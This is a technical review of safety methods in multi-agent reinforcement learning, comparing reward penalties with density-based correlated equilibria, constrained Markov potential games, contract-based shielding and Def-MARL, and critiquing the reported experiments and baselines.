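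Li and Azizan prove that this procedure reaches a joint policy that no agent can make safer on its own. They distinguish this from a team-optimal policy, the safest that the agents could achieve together. If the procedure starts in game B with neither agent braking, braking alone makes no difference, so the first agent keeps its current action under the tie-breaking rule that they suggest. The second agent does the same. The procedure then classifies the encounter as unsafe, although a safe joint action exists.

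They acknowledge that the result depends on the starting policy and the order of updates, and that their method cannot tell hopeless states from states where a joint change would help. In both cases the method makes the agents as safe as it can and ignores reward. This rule is cautious, but it does not find the joint change when one would help.

### Who should bear the penalty

Zhang and colleagues subtract the penalty from every agent's reward, whoever caused the unsafe state. A designer could instead charge only one agent or charge each agent for its own dangerous action. For a penalty above 1, these choices lead to the following Nash equilibria:

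| Who pays | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, if the outcome is unsafe | One fast, one slow; or a mixture that is unsafe with probability $1/P^2$ | Both brake; neither brakes; or a mixture that is nearly always unsafe |
| Only agent 1, if the outcome is unsafe | Agent 1 slow, agent 2 fast | Neither brakes |
| Each agent that goes fast or does not brake | Both slow | Both brake |

Penalizing only agent 1 makes game A safe. Agent 2 always goes fast, so agent 1 goes slow and the risky mixture disappears. But agent 1 then gets a payoff of 1 in every encounter, while agent 2 gets 4. In game B, the same rule fails badly because agent 2 has no reason to brake and agent 1 cannot prevent the harm alone.

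Penalizing agents for their own actions gives a single, safe equilibrium in both games. In game A, that equilibrium is "both slow", which has the highest total. However, the designer has to know which actions are dangerous, whereas part of the appeal of reward modification is that it requires only a list of unsafe states. The penalty also applies to actions that turn out to be harmless, such as going fast in game A when the other agent is slow.

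The idea behind a road toll is to charge an agent for the harm it does to others. In Garrido-Merchán's example, drivers choose between a road that always has a travel cost of 1 and a road whose travel cost equals the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road, so the average cost is 1. A toll equal to the extra congestion each driver causes moves half the drivers to the first road and lowers the average travel cost to 0.75. In game A, an agent that goes fast always lowers the other's original reward by 2, so a toll of 2 would lead both agents to go slow.

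Another way to assign responsibility is to give each agent a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a fixed default action. Garrido-Merchán shows that using difference rewards leaves the pure Nash equilibria of a game with a shared reward unchanged, because the subtracted amount does not depend on what the agent does.

A difference reward cannot remove the bad equilibrium in game B. Suppose braking is the default action and the designer applies the difference only to the penalty. Each agent is then penalized only for harm that it could have prevented alone. If exactly one agent brakes, the other receives the full penalty $P$. If neither brakes, replacing one agent's action with braking would still leave the outcome unsafe, so neither agent is penalized.

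### Limits above zero

The problem becomes harder if the designer allows unsafe outcomes up to a limit. For a single agent, Paternain and colleagues proved that a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists under mild conditions. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that this result does not extend to several agents that act independently.

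In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in its return equals the change in a single function, the potential, which is the same for all agents. Games with a shared reward are the simplest case. Independent learning is easier in potential games because agents that change their policies one at a time, and only to improve their own return, cannot come back to an earlier combination of policies.

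Alatur and colleagues first prove that subtracting the same penalty from every agent's reward in a potential game produces another potential game. This is a reason to penalize all agents equally. If the penalty applies only to agent 1 in game A, for instance, no single function matches both agents' incentives any more.

Their counterexample has two agents with a shared reward. Each chooses action 1 or 2:

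| | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 picks 2** | 2 | 4, with a cost of 1 |

The expected cost must be at most 1/2. If the agents choose independently, they do best when each picks action 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 71%. The expected cost is then exactly 1/2, and the expected reward is about 3.09.

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ replaces the limit with the objective

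$$\text{reward}+\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\text{cost}\right)$$

The penalized reward is $3+\lambda/2$ if both agents pick action 1 and $4-\lambda/2$ if both pick action 2. The second is larger when $\lambda<1$, and the first is larger when $\lambda>1$. At $\lambda=1$ both equal 3.5, and every other policy scores lower. So no multiplier leads to the policy with a reward of 3.09. The agents either both pick action 1 and give up some reward, or both pick action 2 and always incur the cost, which is twice the limit.

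If the agents shared a coin and both picked action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they would get an expected reward of 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2. Alatur and colleagues explain that the failure comes from requiring independent policies, because the best joint policy may not split into a separate policy for each agent. The counterexample therefore does not apply directly to the correlated joint policies of Zhang and colleagues, although a learner with a coordinating device would still have to find the right mixture at $\lambda=1$.

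Even when the two values agree, a policy that is optimal under the multiplier can break the limit or fail to be an equilibrium. In a second example, Alatur and colleagues change both rewards of 2 to 3. The best reward within the limit is then 3.5, the same as the value at $\lambda=1$. But at that multiplier, reward minus cost is 3 for every combination of actions, so every policy is optimal. One such policy always incurs the cost, which breaks the limit. Another has both agents choose at random. It meets the limit but is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise the expected reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always picking action 2 and still stay within the limit.

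Another example is a 4-by-4 grid in which two agents start in the same corner and try to reach a target within six steps. The expected number of collisions must not exceed 0.1. In one solution to the penalized problem, the agents collide once in every run, which violates this limit.

With a limit of zero, a large enough penalty makes the first counterexample harmless. Above $P=1$, "both pick 1" has the highest penalized reward, so a central procedure would select it. But "both pick 2" remains an equilibrium until $P$ reaches 2, so independent learners could still settle there. Above 2, action 1 is better whatever the other agent does. The size of the penalty needed therefore depends on how agents reach a solution, even in a game where a finite penalty is enough for both a central procedure and independent learners.

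Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps the limit as an explicit constraint. The agents start from a joint policy that meets the limit. In each round, every agent looks for its best policy within the limit while the others keep theirs fixed, and only the agent with the largest gain switches to its new policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. The resulting equilibrium meets the limit but may not be the best one.

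Finding a starting policy can be hard, but if there is only one limit, the designer can treat all agents as a single agent and minimize the cost, ignoring the reward. This problem has a deterministic solution, which can always be split into a separate policy for each agent. In game B that solution is "both brake", so the algorithm would start outside the trap. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) also concludes that multipliers offer no clear guarantee in these games, and develops a different algorithm that the agents can run independently.

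### When the modified game is the real one

The original rewards may no longer matter after training, in which case it does not matter whether a policy is an equilibrium of the original game. For example, a company that owns every robot in a warehouse chooses all their rewards. If the robots stop learning when they are put to work, or continue learning with the penalty in place, none of them acts on the original reward. The slow agent in game A could still gain 1 in original reward by changing its policy, but it is not trained to pursue that gain. The penalized reward is a better description of what the company wants, so the modified game is the relevant one.

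Garrido-Merchán takes a similar view of rewards that encourage cooperation. If each agent in game A received the sum of both rewards, "both slow" would be the only equilibrium, and each agent would receive 6. Summing the rewards may be the right engineering decision, but he insists that designers report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve the original one. By that standard, a penalized policy's regret in the original game is informative only if someone may still act on the original rewards.

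This reply answers only the first objection. The risky mixture in game A and "neither brakes" in game B are also equilibria of the modified games, so full control over the rewards does not ensure that separate learners find the safe equilibrium.

The first objection applies again when the agents have different owners. A road toll works because drivers pay it. Suppose two delivery companies train their vehicles with the penalty in game A but lose nothing themselves when an outcome is unsafe. The owner of the slow vehicle could retrain it on the original reward and gain 1 per encounter. The other vehicle's reward would fall from 4 to 2, and every encounter would be unsafe. A regulator could turn the penalty into a real fine, but would have to enforce it. If the regulator detected only one unsafe encounter in 20, the fine would have to exceed 20 to have the effect of a penalty above 1. Garrido-Merchán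 lists credible commitment as an open problem for learning systems, because an owner can always retrain an agent.

Separate training causes problems even when every agent's reward is sensible. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) trained the agents in each pair separately, as if they came from different vendors, and then put them in the same environment. In one test, two agents had to pass through the same narrow gap to reach targets on opposite sides. Each received 50 for reaching its target and −1 for every step. Altmann and colleagues report marked drops in performance and potentially dangerous failures once the agents acted together. A penalty for collisions would not have helped during this training, because an agent that trains alone has no other agent to collide with.

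## A test against equilibria chosen by state density

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that does not change the rewards and uses the designer's requirement only to choose among the equilibria a game already has. They compared it with modifying the rewards through a penalty in three small games. In their first three runs, the new method led to far fewer unsafe visits than the penalty in two of the games. In 20 more runs, reported in an appendix, it led to clearly fewer in only one game.

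### The equilibrium with the smallest density error

A density-based correlated equilibrium is a joint policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\varphi(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{reg}_\pi(s,i,a_i,a_i')\le 0\ \text{ for all } s,i,a_i,a_i'$$

The density error $\varphi$ measures how far the policy is from meeting the requirement. It has three versions:

- **Minimum density**, for safety: $\varphi(\pi)=\sum_{s\in S^*}\rho^\pi(s)$
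- **Frequency matching**: $\varphi(\pi)=\big|\sum_{s\in S^*}\rho^\pi(s)-c\big|$, where $c$ is the target density
- **Minimum density gap**, for fairness: $\varphi(\pi)=\big|\sum_{s\in S_1}\rho^\pi(s)-\sum_{s\in S_2}\rho^\pi(s)\big|$

Qin and colleagues had a single agent maximize its return within limits on density. The method here instead optimizes density subject to the equilibrium conditions. Limits on density may be impossible to meet, but every Markov game has at least one stationary equilibrium, so there is always one to select. The designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty size or threshold. However, the selected policy may fall far short of the requirement, as in game A.

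The rule also ignores reward when several equilibria have the same density error. At the crossing, the robots never jam if they use the coordinating device or if robot 1 always gives way. Both equilibria therefore have a density error of zero, although the expected total per encounter is 10.5 with the device and 9 when robot 1 always gives way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many equilibria can tie like this and leave a second selection step to future work.

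### Alternating between a linear program and new value estimates

Both the density and the return are sums over the occupancy measure, so one table of unknowns $f(s,a)$ can stand for both. For safety, the problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{f\ge 0}\ &\sum_{s\in S^*}\sum_{a} f(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\\ &\sum_{a_{-i}} f(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big[Q_i(s,a_i',a_{-i})-Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]\le 0\\ &\sum_{a} f(s,a)=\eta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{a}P(s\mid s',a)\,f(s',a)\end{aligned}$$

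The second line contains the equilibrium conditions and the third is the flow equation. Everything here is linear in $f$ once the $Q$ values are fixed, so the algorithm, Density-Based Correlated Policy Iteration (DBCPI), alternates between solving for $f$ and updating the $Q$ values:

1. Hold the $Q$ values fixed and solve the linear program for $f$.
2. Divide each entry of $f$ by its state's total to get a joint policy $\pi$.
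3. Re-estimate the $Q$ values under $\pi$ from observed transitions. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$, move $Q_i(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(s',a')\,Q_i(s',a')$.
4. Return to step 1 with the new values.

Zhang and colleagues ran 250 iterations as $\alpha$ fell from 0.3 to 0.001. For frequency and fairness, a standard trick replaces the absolute value with two linear inequalities.

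The flow equation contains the transition probabilities, so the designer must know or estimate them. A penalty also works with learners that have no model of the environment. The program has one unknown for each pair of state and joint action, so it grows very quickly with the number of agents.

The equilibrium conditions in the program differ slightly from those in the definition, because $f$ multiplies each regret by how often the recommendation occurs. This doesn't change the sign of the regret in states that the agents visit. But every term is zero in a state they never visit, so the condition holds there for any policy, whereas the definition still requires an equilibrium. An agent might therefore follow its recommendation only because of how the other agents would act in some unvisited state, even if they would have no reason to act that way once there.

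### A theorem for agents that already agree

Zhang and colleagues prove that the $Q$ values converge to those of a density-based equilibrium. Three of the assumptions are standard: the agents keep trying every action in every state, rewards are bounded, and the learning rate falls at a suitable speed. The fourth is very strong. In every iteration $t$, the selected policy $\pi_t$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big[Q_i^t(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q_i^t(s,a)\big]$$

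for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every other joint policy $\pi'$. Each agent must get the highest value that any joint action could give it, all at the same time. At the crossing, robot 1 does best if it drives on while robot 2 slows down, and robot 2 does best if the roles are reversed, so no policy satisfies the condition. Where a policy does satisfy it, the agents have nothing to disagree about, and the density criterion can only break ties between policies that are already best for everyone.

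In their experiments, the density error levelled off without this condition. They note that this agrees with earlier findings, but one work they cite gives mixed support. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested a learner whose convergence proof also assumes restrictions on the games that arise during learning. Both grid games they used violated these restrictions. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single equilibrium $Q$ function, but not always in the second, which has three.

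Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that two turn-taking games can have the same $Q$ function but different equilibria. In their example, each player can keep or send. Player 2 wants to do whatever player 1 does, while player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, so the only stationary equilibrium is random. A second game has the same $Q$ values but a different equilibrium, and differs from the first only in its rewards. The result applies to DBCPI too, because its linear program uses the rewards only through the $Q$ values. The program would therefore return the same policy for both games, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

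Such failures also occur outside specially constructed games. Zinkevich and colleagues also generated random games in which both players act at once. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight selection rules they tried settled on a stationary equilibrium, though utilitarian selection settled into a repeating cycle of policies about 99% of the time. An efficient general guarantee for stationary policies is unlikely, since the hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues holds even for approximate equilibria with a fixed margin of error.

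Two of the three test games belong to easier classes. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proved that certain variants of correlated-Q learning converge in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have the same interests. The proof does not cover choosing equilibria by state density, but it is a reason not to generalize from smooth learning curves in such games to other games.

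### Three games and nine requirements

In Fair Gamble, two gamblers each pick a number from 0 to 2, and how the numbers compare determines which of three games they play. Game 1 pays nothing. In game 2, one gambler wins 0.5 and the other loses 0.5. In game 3, the stake is 1. Chance decides who wins.

In Hunters, three hunters each choose between hunting and guarding their village. A hunter who leaves the village to hunt gets 1, and the others get 0.1. A hunter who guards earns 0.5 for everybody. A hunter who is already outside and keeps hunting gets 0.5, while the others lose 0.5. If at most one hunter guards the village, the hunters receive −3.

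In Collect and Explore, three agents stranded in a forest share one reward, which is 1 for exploring and 0.3 for collecting food nearby. Only one can explore at a time, and if several try to, one is chosen at random.

Each game comes with three requirements:

| | Safety | Frequency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair Gamble** | Never play game 3 | Play game 3 10% of the time | Play games 1 and 2 equally often |
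| **Hunters** | At least two hunters stay in the village | At most one hunter guards 10% of the time | Hunter 1 hunts as often as hunters 2 and 3 together |
| **Collect and Explore** | Agent 1 never goes out | Agent 1 goes out 10% of the time | Agent 1 explores as often as agents 2 and 3 together |

For the safety tasks, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward of 1.5 in Fair Gamble and Hunters and 0.5 in Collect and Explore. They also tried the constrained method on all nine tasks, with both a tight and a loose limit on the density error. The tight limit was 0.05 throughout, and the loose limit was 5 in Fair Gamble and Hunters and 25 in Collect and Explore.

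They report three measures, all of which should be close to zero:

- **Density error:** $\varphi$, calculated from the table $f$ that the linear program returns.
- **Flow error:** the largest violation of the flow equation in any state. If it is large, $f$ is not the occupancy measure of any policy, and the density error calculated from it is unreliable.
- **Maximum regret:** the largest regret of any agent for any recommendation. It is multiplied by $f$, as in the linear program, so a value of 2 could mean a gain of 2 on a recommendation with a density of 1, or a gain of 0.04 on one with a density of 50.

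### What a perfect algorithm would score

The safety requirement is easy to reconcile with equilibrium in all three games. In Fair Gamble, each gambler's expected reward is zero whatever they choose, so no one can gain by ignoring a recommendation. Every joint policy is therefore a correlated equilibrium, including those that avoid game 3. In Collect and Explore, agents 2 and 3 can do all the exploring without losing reward, and a policy with the highest shared reward is always an equilibrium. In Hunters, a rota in which two hunters guard and the third hunts from the village appears stable, because a guard who left would trigger the −3 and the hunter would earn less by guarding.

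The lowest possible density error for safety is therefore zero or very close to it, apart from any visit at the start. A higher error means the algorithm failed to find the target equilibrium.

This also makes the three games a limited test of penalties. An original game and its modified version can lack a common equilibrium only if every original equilibrium carries some risk, as in game A. Each of the three games has at least one original equilibrium without risk.

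### Safety results in 3 runs and in 20

The main results are averages over three runs, and the appendix gives averages and standard deviations over 20:

| Game and method | Density error, 3 runs | Density error, 20 runs | Maximum regret, 3 runs | Maximum regret, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble, penalty 1.5 | 17.7 | 8.7 ± 14.3 | 0.11 | 0.18 ± 0.35 |
| Fair Gamble, density-based | 1.2 | 8.1 ± 14.3 | 0.16 | 0.15 ± 0.34 |
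| Hunters, penalty 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 ± 1.6 | 0.84 | 2.81 ± 1.75 |
| Hunters, density-based | 14.1 | 11.5 ± 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Collect and Explore, penalty 0.5 | 23.8 | 20.7 ± 16.8 | 1.43 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| Collect and Explore, density-based | 0.4 | 2.2 ± 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.22 ± 0.67 |

The first three runs cannot be among the 20, because in Collect and Explore the penalty's regrets total about 4.3 over those three runs but only 1.4 over the 20.

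In Fair Gamble, the large advantage of the density-based method disappeared. With a standard deviation of 14 between runs, an average over three runs has a standard error of about 8, so luck could easily have produced the original difference. The two methods should behave almost identically here, because maximizing the penalized total return is the same as minimizing the density of game 3. One gambler's win is the other's loss, so the total return is zero without the penalty and exactly $-2P$ times that density with it.

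It is more puzzling that both methods still played game 3 more than 8% of the time. Noise in the learned $Q$ values probably caused this. The true regret is zero for every policy, but Zhang and colleagues measured average regrets between 0.15 and 0.20 over the 20 runs. If chance wins make one number look slightly better than another, the linear program rules out recommendations that are actually harmless. Allowing a small positive regret in the program would probably have helped both methods.

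Collect and Explore is the one clear success for the density-based method. Agent 1 was out 2.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% under the penalty, and the difference is more than four times its standard error. In theory any positive penalty would have been enough, because the original reward is the same whichever agent explores. But the penalty may have been too small to learn from. The $Q$ values in this game can reach 130 or more, and sending agent 1 out once instead of agent 2 changes them by only about 0.5, which small estimation errors could hide. The density-based method is less affected by such errors because it counts the unsafe visits directly and needs the $Q$ values only for the equilibrium conditions. A penalty of 5 or 50 might have worked much better, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one.

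In Hunters, by contrast, the penalty reduced the share of unsafe time to 1.7%, while the density-based method left it at 11.5%. But the penalty's average regret was 2.81, so at least one hunter usually had something to gain by ignoring its recommendations, whereas the density-based policies were very close to equilibrium. Neither method found the safe equilibrium that seems to exist. The penalty's average flow error was also 4.31, with a standard deviation of 18.43, which would arise if one run out of 20 failed completely and the others were fine.

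The added penalty may contribute little to the hunters' safety, because the original reward already includes a punishment of 3 for nearly the same condition. Utilitarian CE-Q might have done as well without the added penalty, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that control for any of the games.

### Regret in the original and the modified game

In nine extra safety runs with a penalty, they compared the final policy's regret in the original game and the modified game. Regret was higher in the original game in seven of the nine runs, which they present as evidence of the method's disadvantage. Theory predicts this direction, because the policy is trained for low regret only in the modified game. But they do not report the size of the differences, and if regret were equally likely to be higher in either game, a result of seven or more out of nine would occur 9% of the time.

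It is also unclear whether the penalty's regrets in the table are for the original game or the one with modified rewards. By definition, the maximum regret uses the last $Q$ values of training, which for the penalty come from the modified rewards. If Zhang and colleagues did not recalculate these values for the original game, the regret of 2.81 in Hunters means that the learner had not reached an equilibrium even of the game it was trained on, a failure of learning that a better learner might avoid. If they did recalculate them, the 2.81 reflects the conflict between the two games.

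### Frequency and fairness results

For these requirements the only competitor is the constrained method. These are the results for frequency over 20 runs:

| Game and measure | Density-based | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Gamble, density error | 9.6 ± 7.3 | 5.7 ± 1.6 | 6.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fair Gamble, regret | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Hunters, density error | 7.7 ± 5.3 | 2.6 ± 4.7 | 5.4 ± 1.2 |
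| Hunters, regret | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Collect and Explore, density error | 11.4 ± 4.8 | 1.3 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 5.9 |
| Collect and Explore, regret | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

If the target was a density of 10, meaning 10% of the time, agents that never visited the target states would have an error of 10. The density-based method's average error was between 7.7 and 11.4, so it did little better than never visiting them, and slightly worse in Collect and Explore. An error above 10 can only come from too many visits, so in some runs in those two environments agent 1 spent more than 20% of its time in the target states.

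This conflicts with the plots of individual runs in the main text, where the share of visits gradually approaches the target with only a few exceptions. Zhang and colleagues plotted few runs and do not explain how they chose them. They also do not give the value of $c$ they used. In their formula for the requirement, $c$ is a share of time, but calculating the density error requires a density.

The tight limit had a lower density error and a higher regret in all three games. It did not work as intended either. A policy within the limit would have an error of at most 0.05, but the average errors are much higher, so the solver must often have returned tables that violated the constraint. In Fair Gamble, the tables also violated the flow equation, by 13.5 on average, which makes the density error of 5.7 almost meaningless.

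The density-based method's fairness errors over 20 runs were 23.5 in Fair Gamble, 2.8 in Hunters and 4.3 in Collect and Explore. An error of 23.5 would arise, for example, if the gamblers spent 60% of their time on game 1 and 36.5% on game 2. Because every policy in Fair Gamble is an equilibrium, a linear program with correct $Q$ values would have eliminated this error. In Collect and Explore, the first three runs gave an error of 0.002, the best result in the paper. Over 20 runs, however, the tight limit did better on both measures, with an error of 0.07 and a regret of 0.27, against 4.3 and 0.31 for the density-based method.

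Over 20 runs, the density-based method did not have the lowest average density error in any of the nine tasks, though it had the lowest average regret in seven of them. It is good at staying close to the original equilibria, but not at finding the ones that meet the requirement, which it was developed to do.

### How fair the comparison was to the penalty

Zhang and colleagues used one penalty size per game and do not explain how they chose it. They object to reward modification partly because it needs careful tuning, yet they did no tuning, so the experiment cannot show how much tuning it needs or how well a tuned penalty works. A sweep of penalty sizes like that of Roy and colleagues would have taken little compute. The average running time with a penalty was about the same as for the density-based method, and training involved only two or three agents with eight or nine joint actions per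 state.

A sweep over penalty sizes would also have shown the trade-off between safety and regret. In Hunters, one method has fewer unsafe visits and the other has less regret. With only one penalty tested, it is unclear whether a smaller one would have kept most of the safety with much less regret.

The choice of highlighted results also favours the new method. To compare accuracy, Zhang and colleagues picked four tasks in which they considered the regrets and flow errors comparable. They left out safety in Hunters, where the penalty had a regret of 0.84 and a density error of 0.8, against 14.1 for the new method. They included safety in Collect and Explore, where the penalty's regret was higher than in Hunters, at 1.43, but its density error was worse than the new method's.

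### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Other researchers have developed the two ideas behind them, which are limits on the agents' joint behaviour and objectives that depend on how often the agents visit each state.

The constrained baseline was a weak representative of its kind. Zhang and colleagues did not test the algorithm in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, which uses an adaptive multiplier and provably converges to a correlated equilibrium of a game with limits. After $T$ iterations, the amount by which its policy can exceed the limits is bounded in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so running a hundred times as many iterations reduces the bound to a tenth.

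An equilibrium under limits also differs from the equilibrium concept Zhang and colleagues used to score the constrained method. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) defines a constrained equilibrium as a policy within the limits from which no agent can gain by a departure that also stays within them. In game A with a limit of zero unsafe outcomes, "one fast, one slow" is such an equilibrium. The slow agent would gain 1 by going fast, but that would break the limit. Ordinary regret still counts that gain, so some of the regret that Zhang and colleagues measured for the constrained method could come from departures that the limit forbids. Whether that regret should count depends on whether anyone can enforce the limit once the agents are in use.

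Ni and colleagues also studied when such equilibria exist. If each agent has its own limit, a general guarantee requires that every agent can stay within its limit by some margin, whatever the others do. For vehicles, this would mean each could prevent every collision alone. If all agents share the same limits, a much weaker condition is enough. Their results are for games with a fixed number of steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues use an infinite horizon.

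*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating requirements through visits, although its discussion of related work does not mention density-based equilibria. In these games, an agent's utility can be any continuous function of the agents' occupancy measures that is concave in that agent's own measure. The utility could include a term for the gap between visits to two states. The requirement would then be part of each agent's objective, as with a penalty, but its strength could depend on how often the agents visit a state.

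They prove that these games always have Nash equilibria in which no agent randomizes between policies. Their algorithm searches for one by reducing an upper bound on exploitability, the most that any agent could gain by switching to a different policy for the whole game. They also calculate the exploitability of the result exactly, by solving a separate optimization problem for each agent, which is a stricter check than a regret based on noisy $Q$ values. However, the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and needs to know the transition probabilities.

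Gemp and colleagues leave the task of suitably defining correlated equilibrium for these games to future work. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the framework in another way, by letting an agent's utility depend on how its state visits compare with the group average. Agents can then prefer to spend time in the same states as the others or in different ones.

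## Other multi-agent comparisons with penalty baselines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who proposed density-based equilibria, tested one penalty size per game, with two or three agents. Other researchers have trained up to 16 agents on harder tasks, using penalties as either the method under study or the baseline. The penalties usually made the agents safer, but often also made them slower or less useful. It is harder to tell how much of that loss comes from the penalties themselves rather than from the penalty sizes and training settings the researchers chose.

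### Penalties for breaking factory rules

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) is an early example that trains up to eight agents in a simulated factory with a 5-by-5 grid of machines. Each agent has 50 steps to carry an item through four processing tasks and then to the exit. It earns 1 per finished task and loses 0.1 per step. Further penalties enforce the factory's rules: 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths, 0.2 for using a machine (to discourage joining the wrong queue), 0.4 for a collision and 1 for moving during an emergency stop.

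With four agents, small penalties were enough to minimize path violations and wrong queues, while collisions needed a larger one. Together, the three penalties clearly reduced violations without slowing the agents. With eight agents, the same penalties also reduced violations, but the agents needed more steps under all three learning algorithms.

Ritz and colleagues then phased in the penalties. They penalized only path violations for the first 2,000 of 5,000 episodes, then added the other penalties at episodes 2,000 and 3,000. Violations ended up almost as low as when all penalties applied from the start. Agents that learned independently also finished almost as fast as agents without any rule penalties. Two algorithms that train on a shared team reward gained less speed.

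At each change, however, Ritz and colleagues also reset the share of random actions to 25% and restarted the optimizer's momentum. The agents with constant penalties never got this second round of exploration, which may explain part of the difference.

The emergency stop was the only rule that conflicted with finishing quickly. Six agents trained with its penalty from the start obeyed it but did not finish within 50 steps. When the penalty was introduced at episode 2,500, they obeyed it and finished. This result is hard to interpret because the whole reward in this test was a change in potential, with no discounting and a final potential of zero. Taken literally, this design gives every run the same total reward, for the same reason that Ng and colleagues' shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The agents would then have earned no extra reward by finishing or obeying the rule.

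Ritz and colleagues preferred penalties to forbidding actions. If several agents need the same exit, forbidding moves might prevent collisions, but it would not teach the agents to take turns. They could then block each other forever. Ritz and colleagues did not test a method that forbids actions.

### Blocking unsafe actions with contracts

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when each agent has its own shield. In the paper's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, much like "both fast" in game A. If each shield has to ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields must remove action 1. The team then can't choose (1, 0), which is safe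 and has the highest reward.

Their solution is a contract, a set of promises with one for each agent. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, its shield enforces this, and agent 1's shield can safely allow action 1. Before training, an algorithm checks many candidate contracts in two steps:

1. The promises together must imply the safety rule for the whole team.
2. Starting from all states in which no promise is broken, the algorithm repeatedly removes those where no choice of individual shields keeps every possible next state in the set. The contract passes if the starting state remains.

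During training, a separate learner uses the team's recent reward to choose among the contracts that passed, and switches contracts only between episodes. Adalat and colleagues prove that every episode is safe under any of these contracts. Unlike a penalty, the method requires a finite model of the environment that includes every possible transition.

The experiments covered six environments with two or three learning agents, with three runs of a million steps each. The search certified 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts for a line of cars and 390 of 4,097 for a food-gathering task. In two environments, ordinary individual shields were impossible, and in a third they had to keep one agent away from the doors it needed to pass. Where ordinary shields worked, contracts led to higher rewards than they did, approaching those of a shielded team under central control.

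The 15 algorithms in the comparison include two learners with a Lagrange multiplier and one that uses CPO, but none is labelled as a penalty baseline. In three of the environments, however, the ordinary reward already contains a penalty: 100 for an unsafe gap between cars, 5 for a deadlock between trains and 1 for a failed attempt to collect food. The learners without shields are therefore penalty baselines in these environments, although Adalat and colleagues did not vary the size of each penalty. In the other three environments, breaking the safety rule carries no penalty, so the learners without shields have no incentive to follow it.

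The multipliers used the same step size everywhere and started at zero, which can lead agents into the trap of game B.

Testing a range of penalty sizes would show how much reward and safety a designer gives up by using a penalty when no suitable model is available. It would not address Adalat and colleagues' main objection, that designers cannot use a penalty to verify that a policy will be safe once it is in use.

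### Three penalty weights on eight tasks

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, did try several sizes. Their method, Def-MARL, is for teams that must minimize a shared cost $J$ without ever entering an unsafe state. A function $h$ is positive in unsafe states and negative elsewhere. Def-MARL looks for the smallest cost budget $z$ for which some joint policy $\pi$ satisfies

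$$\max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi)-z\}\le 0$$

where $h(\pi)$ is the largest value of $h$ during the run. In training, the agents receive random budgets and learn to reduce whichever of the two terms is larger. With a generous budget that is the safety term, and with a tight one it is the cost. After each step, the cost of that step comes off the budget. Once trained, each agent uses the smallest budget at which it predicts that it will stay safe.

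This avoids having to choose a penalty size. It also avoids the instability of a Lagrange multiplier, which can only grow when the constraint limit is zero and makes the policy updates larger as it grows.

In six of the eight tasks, three simulated robots must reach goals, form a line or a circle, pass through a corridor or stay in contact, all without colliding. In the other two, several agents jointly control the legs of a running robot that must not hit a moving wall. The penalty baseline adds $\beta\max\{h,0\}$ to the cost at every step, with $\beta$ set to 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. For a given $\beta$, the penalty is nearly the same for any collision between two robots, because $h$ jumps to 0.5 as soon as they touch and reaches only 0.6 if they overlap completely.

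Under the paper's formulas, two robots that meet head-on at full speed overlap for about 3.3 steps, which adds about 0.037 to the cost at $\beta=0.02$. Each step of delay adds about 0.0037 for a robot that starts one unit from its goal. At this weight, avoiding the collision therefore lowers the total cost if it delays the robot by less than about 10 steps. This limit rises to about 50 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and about 250 at $\beta=0.5$, which is longer than the whole run of 128 steps.

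The comparison also included three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty multiplier during training. One version started the multiplier at 1 and another at 5, and both kept the official step size of $10^{-7}$. With that step size, 100,000 updates with an average measured violation of 1 would raise the multiplier by only 0.01, so five of the six baselines were fixed penalties in practice. The third version used a step size of 0.003, the smallest at which the agents did not ignore the safety constraint, and its training was unstable.

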